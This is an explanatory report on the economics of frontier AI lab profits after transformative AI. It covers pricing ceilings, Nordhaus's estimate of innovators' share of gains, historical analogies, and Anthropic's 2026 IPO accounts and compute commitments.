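# Can a Frontier AI Lab Stay Commercially Dominant After Transformative AI? The Economics of AI Company Profits

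## What it would mean for an AI lab to stay dominant

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. It spends a great deal to train a model before anyone pays to use it, then charges people and businesses for access. If AI becomes able to do most of the work people are now paid to do, the labs could become the most profitable companies in history, or they could end up with little because rivals, suppliers, customers and governments can all take a share.

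As of December 2026, the market leaders are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Pejic (2026) argues in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that Meta and SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, are well behind these three, and that OpenAI is dropping out of contention too. Several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

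Labs mostly sell access to models. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists three channels for Anthropic. Developers and companies connect their own software to Claude through an interface (an API) and pay per token (a short piece of text). Large customers sign contracts for reserved capacity, and individuals buy subscriptions, such as Claude Pro at $20 a month. Labs also sell agents, programs in which a model carries out long tasks with little supervision, especially writing software. Menlo Ventures (2026), in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, estimates that by September 2026 businesses were spending $177 billion a year on putting generative AI to use, and that 69 per cent of it went to the frontier labs. Menlo is a venture capital firm that invested in Anthropic, so its figures may favor the labs.

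The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which an AI system can meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that drives such a change. It could do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or over half of the world's wages in 2016. Or an AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself drive the change. A system that only sped up science could therefore qualify without the full range of human abilities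 that "artificial general intelligence" usually implies.

Economists have since looked for a definition they can measure. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* defines transformative AI as AI that raises growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) to at least three to five times its historical average. All of these definitions concern the size of the change and don't specify who gets the money.

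### Costs, margins and rent

Training a model is a fixed cost, which stays the same however much the lab sells. The marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, which for a lab is mostly the computing needed to answer one more request.

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on training an agent that can do an office job. Each year's worth of work costs the lab $4,000 in computing, and it charges customers $10,000. If it sells one million years of work, it takes in $10 billion and spends $4 billion on computing. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is 60 per cent. But gross margin leaves out the cost of training, and once that is included the lab has lost $4 billion. If it sells two million years of work, its gross margin is still 60 per cent, but it has $12 billion left after computing and makes a profit of $2 billion after training.

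Doubling sales has also cut the average cost of a job from $14,000 to $9,000, which gives a large lab an advantage over a small one. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* summarises work by Athey and Scott Morton in which high fixed costs, network effects and data advantages push AI markets towards concentration. In the extreme case, a natural monopoly, one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. But AI models age quickly, so a lab has to pay the fixed cost repeatedly to stay at the frontier.

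Investors who put up $10 billion might have earned 10 per cent elsewhere, so $1 billion of the $2 billion profit is a normal return, the amount needed to keep their money in the business. The other $1 billion is economic rent, income above what is needed to keep a firm or resource in its present use. Value capture is the share of the total benefit that the lab keeps as profit. If each job is worth $100,000 to its buyer, two million jobs create $200 billion of benefit. The lab keeps $2 billion of that, or 1 per cent, and its customers keep $180 billion.

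Menlo Ventures reports that the industry now earns $1.70 in revenue from the use of AI for every $1 it spends developing models. This doesn't mean the labs are profitable, because some of that revenue goes to software firms and the labs must pay to run their models from their share.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

People who disagree about whether the labs will "win" often have different outcomes in mind. A lab might survive, keep a large share of the AI market, earn profits above a normal return, or control a large share of the whole economy. A lab can achieve any of the first three without achieving the next one on the list.

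An AI lab can survive without staying dominant. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that AI will come to resemble the electricity grid, with several providers, near-commodity prices, and most of the value going to users. A lab in that world would cover its costs, pay its investors a normal return and carry on for decades, as electricity companies do.

A lab can also survive while its market share shrinks. OpenAI had half of the business market for language models at the end of 2023 and a quarter by mid-2025, according to Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI is still one of the three leading labs.

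Market share depends heavily on what is counted, so a claim that a lab "has half the market" means little unless one knows which market. For business spending on API access in 2026, Menlo Ventures gives Anthropic 55 per cent, OpenAI 31 and Google 9. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by another venture capital firm from early in the year, gives OpenAI about 56 per cent of what large companies spend. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports that, of 162 companies that named their main platform for building agents in August, 33 per cent chose OpenAI, 24 per cent Google and only 11 per cent Anthropic. The surveys also differ in date and sample. Pejic adds that Google sells much of its AI inside its office software and cloud services, where a tally of API spending misses it.

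A large market share does not guarantee a profit. ChatGPT is still the leading AI product among consumers, yet Pejic puts OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss at 24 times Anthropic's, while acknowledging that the two companies' accounting differs. A small lab could also earn a high rent on a tiny share of the market if some profession could not do without its model.

Controlling a large share of the economy would be dominance on a much larger scale. The $177 billion that businesses spend on AI is less than 0.2 per cent of world output, which exceeds $110 trillion a year. A lab with annual profits of $500 billion would earn more in a year than any company ever has, but its profits would still be less than half of one per cent of world output. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, finds a larger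 share for the largest listed AI firms, which took 11 per cent of the revenue of listed American companies outside finance in 2024. But that group includes Apple and Amazon, which make most of their money from phones, shopping and other older businesses, and it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private at the time. The serious argument that a single lab could control much of the economy relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own more capable successors.

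A lab is commercially dominant when it holds a large share of the AI market and earns above-normal profits from it. This requires more than staying in business but far less than controlling the economy.

### The layers that divide the money

Frost and colleagues describe five layers in the supply of AI: computing hardware, infrastructure such as data centres and cloud services, data, models, and applications. The main parties that share the economic gains are chip makers (Nvidia designs the chips and TSMC manufactures them), data-centre owners (Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle), labs, software firms that build products on the models, and final users, who keep any benefit above the price they pay.

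In the invented example, a customer buying through a software firm might pay $12,000 for a job. The software firm keeps $2,000 and passes $10,000 to the lab, which pays $4,000 to a data-centre owner, who has already spent much of that on chips. Any of these firms could try to take a larger share from the firms it deals with. For example, a data-centre owner can raise the rent if it knows the lab has no other supplier.

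A company that works in several layers is less exposed to this. Google designs its own chips, owns its data centres, trains Gemini and puts it into products that people already use. OpenAI and Anthropic lead in models but sell little computing or cloud capacity to others, though Frost and colleagues note that both are building capacity through partnerships and investment deals. Model developers could also lose ground as AI improves. Agrawal and colleagues summarise a theoretical argument by Chatterji, Rock and Talamás in which intelligence becomes an abundant commodity and the advantage passes to firms with data, relationships and physical assets. In that case, the labs would be poorly placed to profit from transformative AI.

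A layer nobody can do without can still earn little for the firms in it. The economists Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff illustrate this in *The Added-Value Theory of Business* with the glass in a laptop screen. Without light, strong glass there would be no laptops, so glass as a whole is enormously valuable. But several companies make it, and if one of them vanished, the laptop makers would buy from another. Each glass maker therefore contributes only pennies per laptop. Brandenburger and Nalebuff call that contribution added value, which is the total value created with a firm participating minus the total created without it. Under free competition, no firm gets more than its added value. *Value-Based Business Strategy*, by Brandenburger and Stuart, defines added value formally and proves that this limit holds under certain conditions.

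### The ceiling on a lab's price

The same reasoning gives a rule for the highest price a lab can charge. A buyer compares what is left over from each offer, value minus price, and takes the better deal. So the lab keeps its customer only while its own offer leaves the buyer at least as well off as the best rival offer does:

*highest price = value of the lab's product − value of the best rival product + price of the rival product*

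In 1979, two McKinsey consultants, John Forbis and Nitin Mehta, worked out a version of this for industrial equipment. McKinsey Quarterly's *Delivering value to customers* reprints their example, in which the customer's present machine costs $300. A new one does $350 worth of extra work and saves $100 in start-up costs and $200 in running costs, so it is worth $650 more and the customer should pay up to $950. At $950 the customer has no reason to switch, so Forbis and Mehta suggest charging $825 or $850.

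Suppose one lab's agent does work worth $100,000 to a company. A rival's agent does work worth $90,000 and costs $5,000, which leaves the company $85,000 better off. The first lab has to match that, so it can charge at most $15,000, which is the $10,000 difference in value plus the rival's $5,000 price. The table shows what happens as the rival catches up, with its price held at $5,000. The last two columns use the earlier figures of $4,000 of computing per job, two million jobs and $10 billion of training.

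| Value of the rival's work | Highest price for the first lab | Left per job after computing | Profit or loss after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $55,000 | $51,000 | $92 billion |
| $90,000 | $15,000 | $11,000 | $12 billion |
| $95,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 | $2 billion |
| $99,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 | −$6 billion |
| $100,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 | −$8 billion |

The first lab's agent is equally good in every row, and only the rival changes. Once the lead is worth less than $4,000 a job, the lab can no longer pay for its training.

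The ceiling also depends on the rival's price. If the rival also has computing costs of $4,000 and cuts its price to that level, the ceiling in the second row drops to $14,000. The lab then keeps $10,000 a job, which is its added value, the gap in value between the two agents. If the agents are equally good and both labs cut their prices to computing cost, nothing is left to pay for training. Economists call this kind of price war Bertrand competition. In Cournot competition, where a few firms each choose how much to supply, prices stay above marginal cost.

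Under this rule, the price ceiling depends on the lab's lead over its rival and hardly at all on how useful AI is. If both agents improve until the first lab's does work worth $1,000,000 and the rival's does work worth $990,000, the first lab can still charge only $15,000. Its product is ten times as valuable as before, but its price has fallen from 15 per cent of the value of the work to 1.5 per cent. If the rival's agent had reached only $900,000, the ceiling would be $105,000. A lab's prospects after transformative AI therefore depend on whether its lead grows along with the technology, which a forecast of AI's total economic benefit doesn't measure.

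In practice, several things raise or lower the ceiling on what the first lab can charge. If moving to the rival would cost the company $2,000 in testing and retraining, the first lab can charge $17,000. If the rival is short of computing power and has to turn customers away, the first lab can charge those customers more. Even a lab with no AI rival can charge at most $70,000, not the full $100,000, if an employee will do the same job for $70,000 a year. Actual prices are mostly far lower than any of these sums. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that customers outside coding pay Anthropic an average of less than $75 a month per user for Claude's business version, or under $900 a year.

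The history of earlier innovations suggests how much of the benefit a maker usually keeps. Anthropic's accounts indicate what one lab earns today, and a model by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests what happens to prices when three or four labs are in the market. Open-weight models help show how cheap the best rival product can become. The labs' move into software and finished work helps show whether they can earn more by selling directly to users, and SpaceX's computing leases help show how much suppliers take. The dispute over a single surviving private company is about whether one lab could end up with no rivals, and OpenAI's profit cap concerns who would have a claim on the profits if it did.

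## How much of the gains earlier innovators kept

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the benefit their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Almost all the rest went to customers through lower prices. Nordhaus counted only economic rent, which is profit above the normal return on investment and risk.

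### How Nordhaus reached 2.2 per cent

Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep, on average, 7 per cent of the saving from an innovation in the first year, a share known as the appropriability ratio. Suppose every firm in an industry makes a machine for $100, competition holds the price at $100, and one firm finds a way to make it for $80. If nobody can copy the method, the firm can charge just under $100 and keep nearly all of the $20 saving. If everybody can copy it at once, the price drops to $80 and the firm keeps nothing. At Nordhaus's average, the firm would earn $1.40 a machine, the price would fall to $81.40 and buyers would save $18.60.

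The innovator's share then shrinks as patents expire, rivals imitate the method and better products arrive. Nordhaus uses a decay rate of 20 per cent a year. The $1.40 becomes $1.12 in the second year and about 90 cents in the third, while the full $20 saving continues.

Comparing the innovator's profits with the total benefit over time requires a discount rate, because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now. A rate of about 9 per cent reproduces Nordhaus's result. At that rate, an innovation that yields $100 of benefit every year is worth about $1,211 today. The innovator's profits, which start at $7 and shrink by a fifth each year, are worth about $26, or 2.2 per cent of the total benefit.

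The model also gives the share of an economy's sales that innovators earn as rent:

*innovation profits as a share of sales = appropriability ratio × yearly productivity growth ÷ yearly decay*

NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of the paper, gives an example with a ratio of 50 per cent, productivity growth of 2 per cent and decay of 10 per cent. Innovators' profits are then 10 per cent of sales. (The summary prints 2 per cent, which must be a slip, because it also puts these profits at half the return on capital, which is 20 per cent of sales in the example.) With Nordhaus's own estimates and productivity growth of 1 per cent, innovators earn only 0.35 per cent of sales.

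Nordhaus used totals for American business outside farming rather than the accounts of particular inventions. Over 40 years, American companies outside finance earned an average of 5.9 per cent a year after tax, very close to the cost of capital. They should have earned far more if innovators had kept much of the value they created. Nordhaus attributes only 0.19 percentage points of the yearly return on capital to innovation.

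These totals probably understate what a commercial inventor keeps, because some productivity growth comes from public research and ideas free for anyone to use, which no firm could have charged for. NBER contrasts weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public, with drugs, where strong patents may let the maker keep a large part of the gain. Innovators also pay some of their gains to founders and engineers as salaries, which company accounts treat as a cost. But official statistics miss part of the benefit of new goods, and counting it would make the innovators' share smaller. Halving the decay rate to 10 per cent raises the lifetime share to only 3.3 per cent, and even with no decay the share would be only 7 per cent.

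A more recent paper, *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026), estimates that the social return to research and development is either 2.62 or 6.24 times the private return, depending on how one treats the output that rivals lose. The private return would then be 38 or 16 per cent of the social return, much higher than the earlier estimate of 2.2 per cent. But this is the return on research spending, which has to cover the cost of the research before any rent is left, and it leaves out productivity growth that no company's research produced. Both estimates can therefore be right, but the gap between them is a good reason not to assume that 2.2 per cent always holds.

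### What the estimate would mean for AI

If AI created $10 trillion of benefit a year, 2.2 per cent of it would be $220 billion. That would be an enormous profit for one firm, and it is more than all businesses spend on generative AI in a year, by Menlo Ventures' estimate.

One lab would find it hard to take the whole sum, because the estimate covers all innovators, and in AI these include chip designers, data-centre owners and software firms. The profits from an innovation also shrink over time. On a single $10 trillion innovation, Nordhaus's ratios give $700 billion in the first year, $229 billion in the sixth and $75 billion in the eleventh. To keep earning $700 billion a year, a lab would have to keep paying to develop new innovations.

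Investors have expected companies to keep much more than this before. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, gives an example based on the late 1990s, in which computing, software and telecommunications make up 5 per cent of output and their productivity growth jumps from 5 to 15 per cent a year. That initially adds about $75 billion of benefit a year. If the companies could keep 90 per cent of the benefit, their combined value should rise by $6 trillion, which is close to the stock market's actual rise between 1995 and 2000. At the rate of capture Nordhaus estimated, it should rise by $400 billion. Nordhaus attributes the bubble to the alchemist fallacy, in which an alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold expects to sell it at today's price, even though the price will fall once other people learn the trick.

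Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and were expected to invest about twice as much in 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match. The $220 billion would come on top of a normal return on that capital, which could also help pay for the data centres. But any return to shareholders above the normal one would have to come from the $220 billion.

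Early figures for chatbots fit Nordhaus's pattern. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimate that the average user would want $124.50, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users. Worldwide consumer revenue from these tools was about $14.2 billion in 2025. The comparison is loose because it excludes sales to businesses and relies on what people say they would do. A minority of keen users also raises the average, and half of users would accept about $11. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, updates the total to $183 billion for July 2026, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March. The more worrying result for the labs may be that people who used several tools valued access no more than people who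 used one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest this may mean that the average user finds the tools interchangeable.

### Electricity: protection in exchange for a limited return

Electricity changed the economy about as much as any technology has, and the companies that supply it came to earn steady, modest returns. Thomas Edison's first central power station opened in New York in 1882 with 59 customers, who paid about 24 cents per kilowatt-hour. By 1932 two thirds of American homes had electricity, and households paid 5.6 cents.

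The electricity suppliers had plenty of market power. In the late 1920s, 16 holding companies controlled more than three quarters of the country's generation. But by then the industry had accepted public control of its rates in exchange for exclusive franchises. Giberson, in *Samuel Insull's Argument for State Regulation of Monopoly Electric Utilities*, traces this bargain to a proposal that Insull, the head of Chicago Edison, made in an 1898 speech. Georgia, New York and Wisconsin set up state commissions in 1907, and most other states soon followed.

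At first the bargain seems to have suited the companies well. Jarrell (1978), in *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry*, found that after state regulation started, prices rose by about 25 per cent and profits by about 40 per cent. Lyon and Wilson (2012), who revisited the question in *Capture or contract?*, describe Jarrell's finding differently, saying that prices fell more slowly in the states that regulated early, which suggests that the regulators served the companies.

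Today a regulator sets rates that should cover a utility's costs and give its shareholders a fixed return on their investment. S&P Global's *Average gas ROE edges down as electric holds firm in H1 2026* (2026) puts the average permitted return for electric utilities at 9.84 per cent. A utility with $10 billion of shareholders' money invested can therefore expect about $984 million a year, however much its customers value the power. But Utility Dive reports an analysis in which utilities earned significantly more than their permitted returns and kept 14.6 cents of every dollar they collected in 2025.

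A utility's franchise protects it from rivals, but it comes with price control, so the utility's profit isn't tied to the value of its product. No lab has an exclusive territory, so people who predict that labs will become utilities are usually thinking of price competition rather than price control.

### Cisco: right about the internet, wrong about the price

Cisco makes the routers and switches that carry internet traffic. Its revenue grew by nearly 60 per cent a year from 1995 to 2000, according to Sherwood News, and analysts forecast growth of more than 35 per cent a year for the next two years. In March 2000 it was briefly the most valuable company in the world, at over $500 billion. By October 2002 it was worth about $60 billion (Estrada, 2026, *‘Critical infrastructure for the AI era’*). Its share price did not regain its 2000 high until December 2025.

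Cisco's investors were right about how important the internet would become, but they overestimated how fast Cisco's sales could keep growing and how much of the internet's benefit would go to the company that supplied the equipment. Many of Cisco's customers were young telecommunications and internet companies spending money raised from investors, and their orders stopped when that money ran out. Over the two decades after the crash, Cisco became a large, profitable company that grew more slowly. It reported record quarterly revenue of $15.8 billion in May 2026.

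In *The New Economy*, DeLong and Summers (2001) concluded from the crash that dominant positions in high technology had produced profits only where substantial barriers kept rivals out, and that such barriers "were turning out to be remarkably hard to create". Cisco had more protection than most, and the research firm Morningstar still gives it a "wide moat" rating, meaning a durable advantage over competitors. This protected the business, but not investors who had bought the shares at a price that assumed years of extraordinary growth. An AI lab could likewise stay dominant in its market while its shareholders lose most of their money.

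### The personal computer: the layers that rivals could not copy

IBM set the standards for the personal computer in the early 1980s and hired Microsoft to supply the operating system, DOS, but didn't obtain exclusive rights to it. According to InformIT, Microsoft could sell DOS to anyone, and makers of IBM-compatible machines such as Compaq quickly bought it. Customers could then get much the same computer from many firms, but nearly all of those firms needed Microsoft's software and an Intel-designed processor.

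Dedrick and Kraemer (2012), in *Who profits from Innovation in Global Value Chains*, break down the $1,189 wholesale price of a 2005 HP notebook. Microsoft and Intel's gross margins made up 18 per cent of that price, about $214. Taiwanese firms, which did much of the industry's manufacturing, kept 2 per cent, about $24. HP's gross margin was larger, at 28 per cent, but HP had to pay for design, marketing and sales out of it and earned it only on HP-branded machines. Microsoft and Intel also earned money on most of its competitors' machines. Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden, in *Who profits from innovation in global value chains?*, conclude that PC makers earned normal margins while Microsoft and Intel earned "supernormal" profits.

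Competition from compatible processors did little to weaken Intel. In early 1999 it sold 79 per cent of PC processors at an average of about $227 each, while AMD, its main rival, got $78. Intel took 92 per cent of the revenue and was the only company in that market to make a profit.

This is the most encouraging of the three histories for a frontier lab, provided the lab is in Microsoft's position rather than Compaq's. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that the labs are in Microsoft's position. People stayed with Microsoft because their programs ran on its system, whereas a company that buys model access can often switch suppliers by changing a setting. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare the labs to EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI put its scanner revenue back into staying ahead, but it needed a rescue by 1980, the year after its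 chief engineer won a Nobel prize.

An AI lab might keep its lead if its products improve with use. Google beat Microsoft in search this way, without the kind of network that ties people to Facebook. More searches improved its results, which brought more searches. AI coding tools might improve in the same way, but many business customers don't let labs train on their data, which would weaken the effect.

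### Whether AI will behave like an average innovation

Some innovators can keep far more than the 2.2 per cent average. If 98 of 100 equally valuable innovations earn their makers 1 per cent of the benefit and the other two earn 61 per cent, the average is still 2.2 per cent. An investor in a frontier lab is betting that it will be one of the exceptions. The economist Gregory Daco, quoted by Fortune (2026), thinks technological advances tend to produce "a winner-takes-all type of environment", in which large, vertically integrated firms capture the gains first. That would favour Google over a lab that rents its computing.

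The history of ordinary products may not apply to a technology that replaces labour in general, because AI competes with human workers as well as with other machines. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy with a single AI monopolist and finds that the monopolist's profits build up slowly. Early on, even taxing away all of these profits would not raise enough to compensate displaced workers. Once AI is productive enough, the profits exceed those workers' losses.

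Suppose an employee costs $70,000 a year and the computing for an AI replacement costs $65,000. A monopolist can keep at most $5,000 of that. If the computing cost falls to $4,000, it can keep up to $66,000, at least until displaced workers push wages down. Replacing labour therefore increases the potential profit, but it doesn't make it easier to keep rivals out. In a price war between equally good labs, nearly all of the saving would go to their customers.

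Innovators' profits also depend heavily on how large the gains are, though. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI lab Anthropic, consider an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and output grows by 15 per cent a year. Nordhaus's data include nothing comparable, but in his formula, faster productivity growth raises innovators' share of sales even if they keep the same small fraction of each gain. Growth of 5 per cent a year instead of 1 per cent would raise that share from 0.35 to 1.75 per cent. In a world economy of $110 trillion, this is about $1.9 trillion a year for all innovators together, so a lab could become the most profitable company in history while its customers kept nearly all of the benefit.

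## Anthropic's accounts and stock market value in 2026

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times the $1.16 billion it took in a year earlier. It disclosed this in the prospectus (Form S-1) it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter figures, and the shares began trading on 19 November.

### Sales and computing costs

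Revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, then grew by 47 per cent in the third. The revenue and operating results below come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The computing costs come from Cape Fear Advisors (2026), *Anthropic, Amended*, and Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Adjusted income, which leaves out some costs, is calculated from the margins in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The first-quarter figures are approximate because they are the first-half figures minus those for the second quarter.

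| Billions of dollars, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating income | −0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic had committed to a set amount of computing in advance, so when demand jumped, its revenue rose much faster than its computing bill. In the third quarter it added capacity under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year contracts for comparable capacity. The short-term contracts came to $5.0 billion, half of the quarter's computing bill, and revenue per dollar of computing fell to $1.72.

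These computing costs cover both serving customers and developing new models, so they don't give a gross margin. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half, which would mean a gross margin of 85 per cent. But it also gives $9.7 billion for research computing, and together they exceed the total computing bill of about $9 billion, so the split is uncertain. If the $2.4 billion is right, Anthropic resembles the invented lab with the office agent, which earned a lot on each sale but far less once it had paid for training.

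Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, after growing by $6.8 billion in the second. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by about $6.0 billion, so the price cuts cost Anthropic roughly a tenth of that growth, or somewhat less if they also led customers to use Claude more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown mainly to the models, because users disliked several Claude releases while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

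Much of the growth comes from existing customers. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, meaning that the same group of customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, up from 950 a year earlier. But some of the revenue may not last. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months, or about $1.7 to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy.

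### An $80 billion loss, a small loss and a profit

For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion.

Most of the net loss comes from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can take 10 million shares instead of repayment. If the shares are worth $100 each, the note is worth $1 billion. If they rise to $500, the note is worth $5 billion, and the company records a $4 billion loss even though no cash has left its account.

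The Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of a $104 billion net loss over nine months to this kind of charge. The notes do hurt earlier shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company once the notes convert, but the charge has no bearing on whether selling Claude is profitable.

The operating result includes the costs of running the business but not these revaluations. Adjusted operating income also leaves out share-based pay and a charge for matching employees' charitable donations. In the third quarter, adjusted operating income was about $2.5 billion and the operating loss was about $0.6 billion, a difference of $3.1 billion. Donation matching accounts for $2.0 billion of the difference, which leaves about $1.1 billion for share-based pay and any smaller items.

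The donation charge may not recur on that scale, but share-based pay will. Employees accept shares in place of salary, so Anthropic would have to pay more cash if it stopped granting them. A fair measure of the underlying business would therefore count share-based pay as an expense and leave out the donations. By that measure, Anthropic made a profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter, or 8 per cent of revenue.

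Cash flow was also positive. Operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half, and Anthropic spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment, which left about $3.45 billion. It could spend so little because other companies own most of the data centres it uses, and Anthropic pays for them through contracts.

### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

Published totals for Anthropic's spending commitments range from about $390 billion to about $900 billion, mainly because they cover different contracts. The latest total comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

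| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $389.9 billion | Cloud contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX | Kahn |
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for computing services and leased equipment | Tully |
| About $800 billion | Computing commitments in the October prospectus | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, as of 2 November | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | The same, as of 10 November | EconoTimes |

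The October prospectus left the overall total blank, so readers had to add up the contracts. Its main table also omitted an estimated $125 to $150 billion for computing on Google's chips, with delivery between 2028 and 2031. Adding that to the $630 billion gives $755 to $780 billion, which probably explains Mowshowitz's figure of roughly $800 billion. The November amendments gave an official total, which included contracts Anthropic had signed since the end of September.

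Anthropic can't cancel most of this. Tully puts the non-cancellable part of the $630 billion at 70 per cent, or $441 billion. Cape Fear Advisors finds that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the first amendment is conditional or can be terminated. Some of it depends on a supplier raising money or finding a site. The remaining $682 billion or so is firmer, though part of it may still be avoidable, depending on how the filing counts the SpaceX agreements. These are worth up to $120.5 billion, and from early 2027 either side can end them on 90 days' notice.

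Anthropic's clearest obligations are minimum payments to three cloud companies, which it owes even if it doesn't use the machines. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. According to Zinner, Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach.

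Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. The first year's payments are slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion.

Whether Anthropic can afford this depends mostly on growth. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that revenue over the next four quarters would total $193.6 billion if it keeps growing by 47 per cent a quarter, but $81.7 billion if the growth rate drops to about a third of its previous level each quarter, as it did between the second and third quarters. After the $70.7 billion of commitments, the lower total would leave $11 billion for salaries and all other costs, which came to nearly $8 billion in the third quarter alone.

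Even the slow path would not bankrupt Anthropic in 2027. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic is public, but now comes the hard part*, expects it to have roughly $200 billion in cash and short-term investments after the listing. The greater danger comes later in the decade, because commitments through 2030 average about $106 billion a year. To keep compute spending at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $183 billion a year.

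### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers have promised to pay it far less than it has promised to pay its suppliers. Kahn reports that about 80 per cent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate. It has tried to move large customers onto multi-year contracts with minimum spending, but must offer them lower prices in return.

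The prospectus also warns that Anthropic may have to cut its prices. If it had charged 20 per cent less for the same use in the third quarter, its computing bill would have stayed the same but its revenue would have fallen by $3.4 billion, enough to wipe out its adjusted profit.

Several of Anthropic's suppliers carry some of the risk because they also finance the company. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more and Amazon up to $15 billion. But Google can defer part of its money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so Anthropic might not have that money when weak sales make it most necessary. Some suppliers also rely on borrowing to buy chips and build data centres. If lenders lend less, Anthropic could receive its computing capacity late, at a higher price, or not at all.

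Amodei has described a timing problem in which Anthropic must arrange computing years before it knows what revenue that computing will bring. It could lose customers to rivals if it orders too little, or be unable to pay if it orders too much. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the tenth percentile, meaning growth has about a one in ten chance of turning out worse. The safety of this plan depends on the forecast behind it, and no lab has a long record of forecasting demand.

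### OpenAI, Google and the business market

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50 per cent more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its revenue grew about as fast as Anthropic's, from a smaller base. Its adjusted operating loss widened from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, but fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue.

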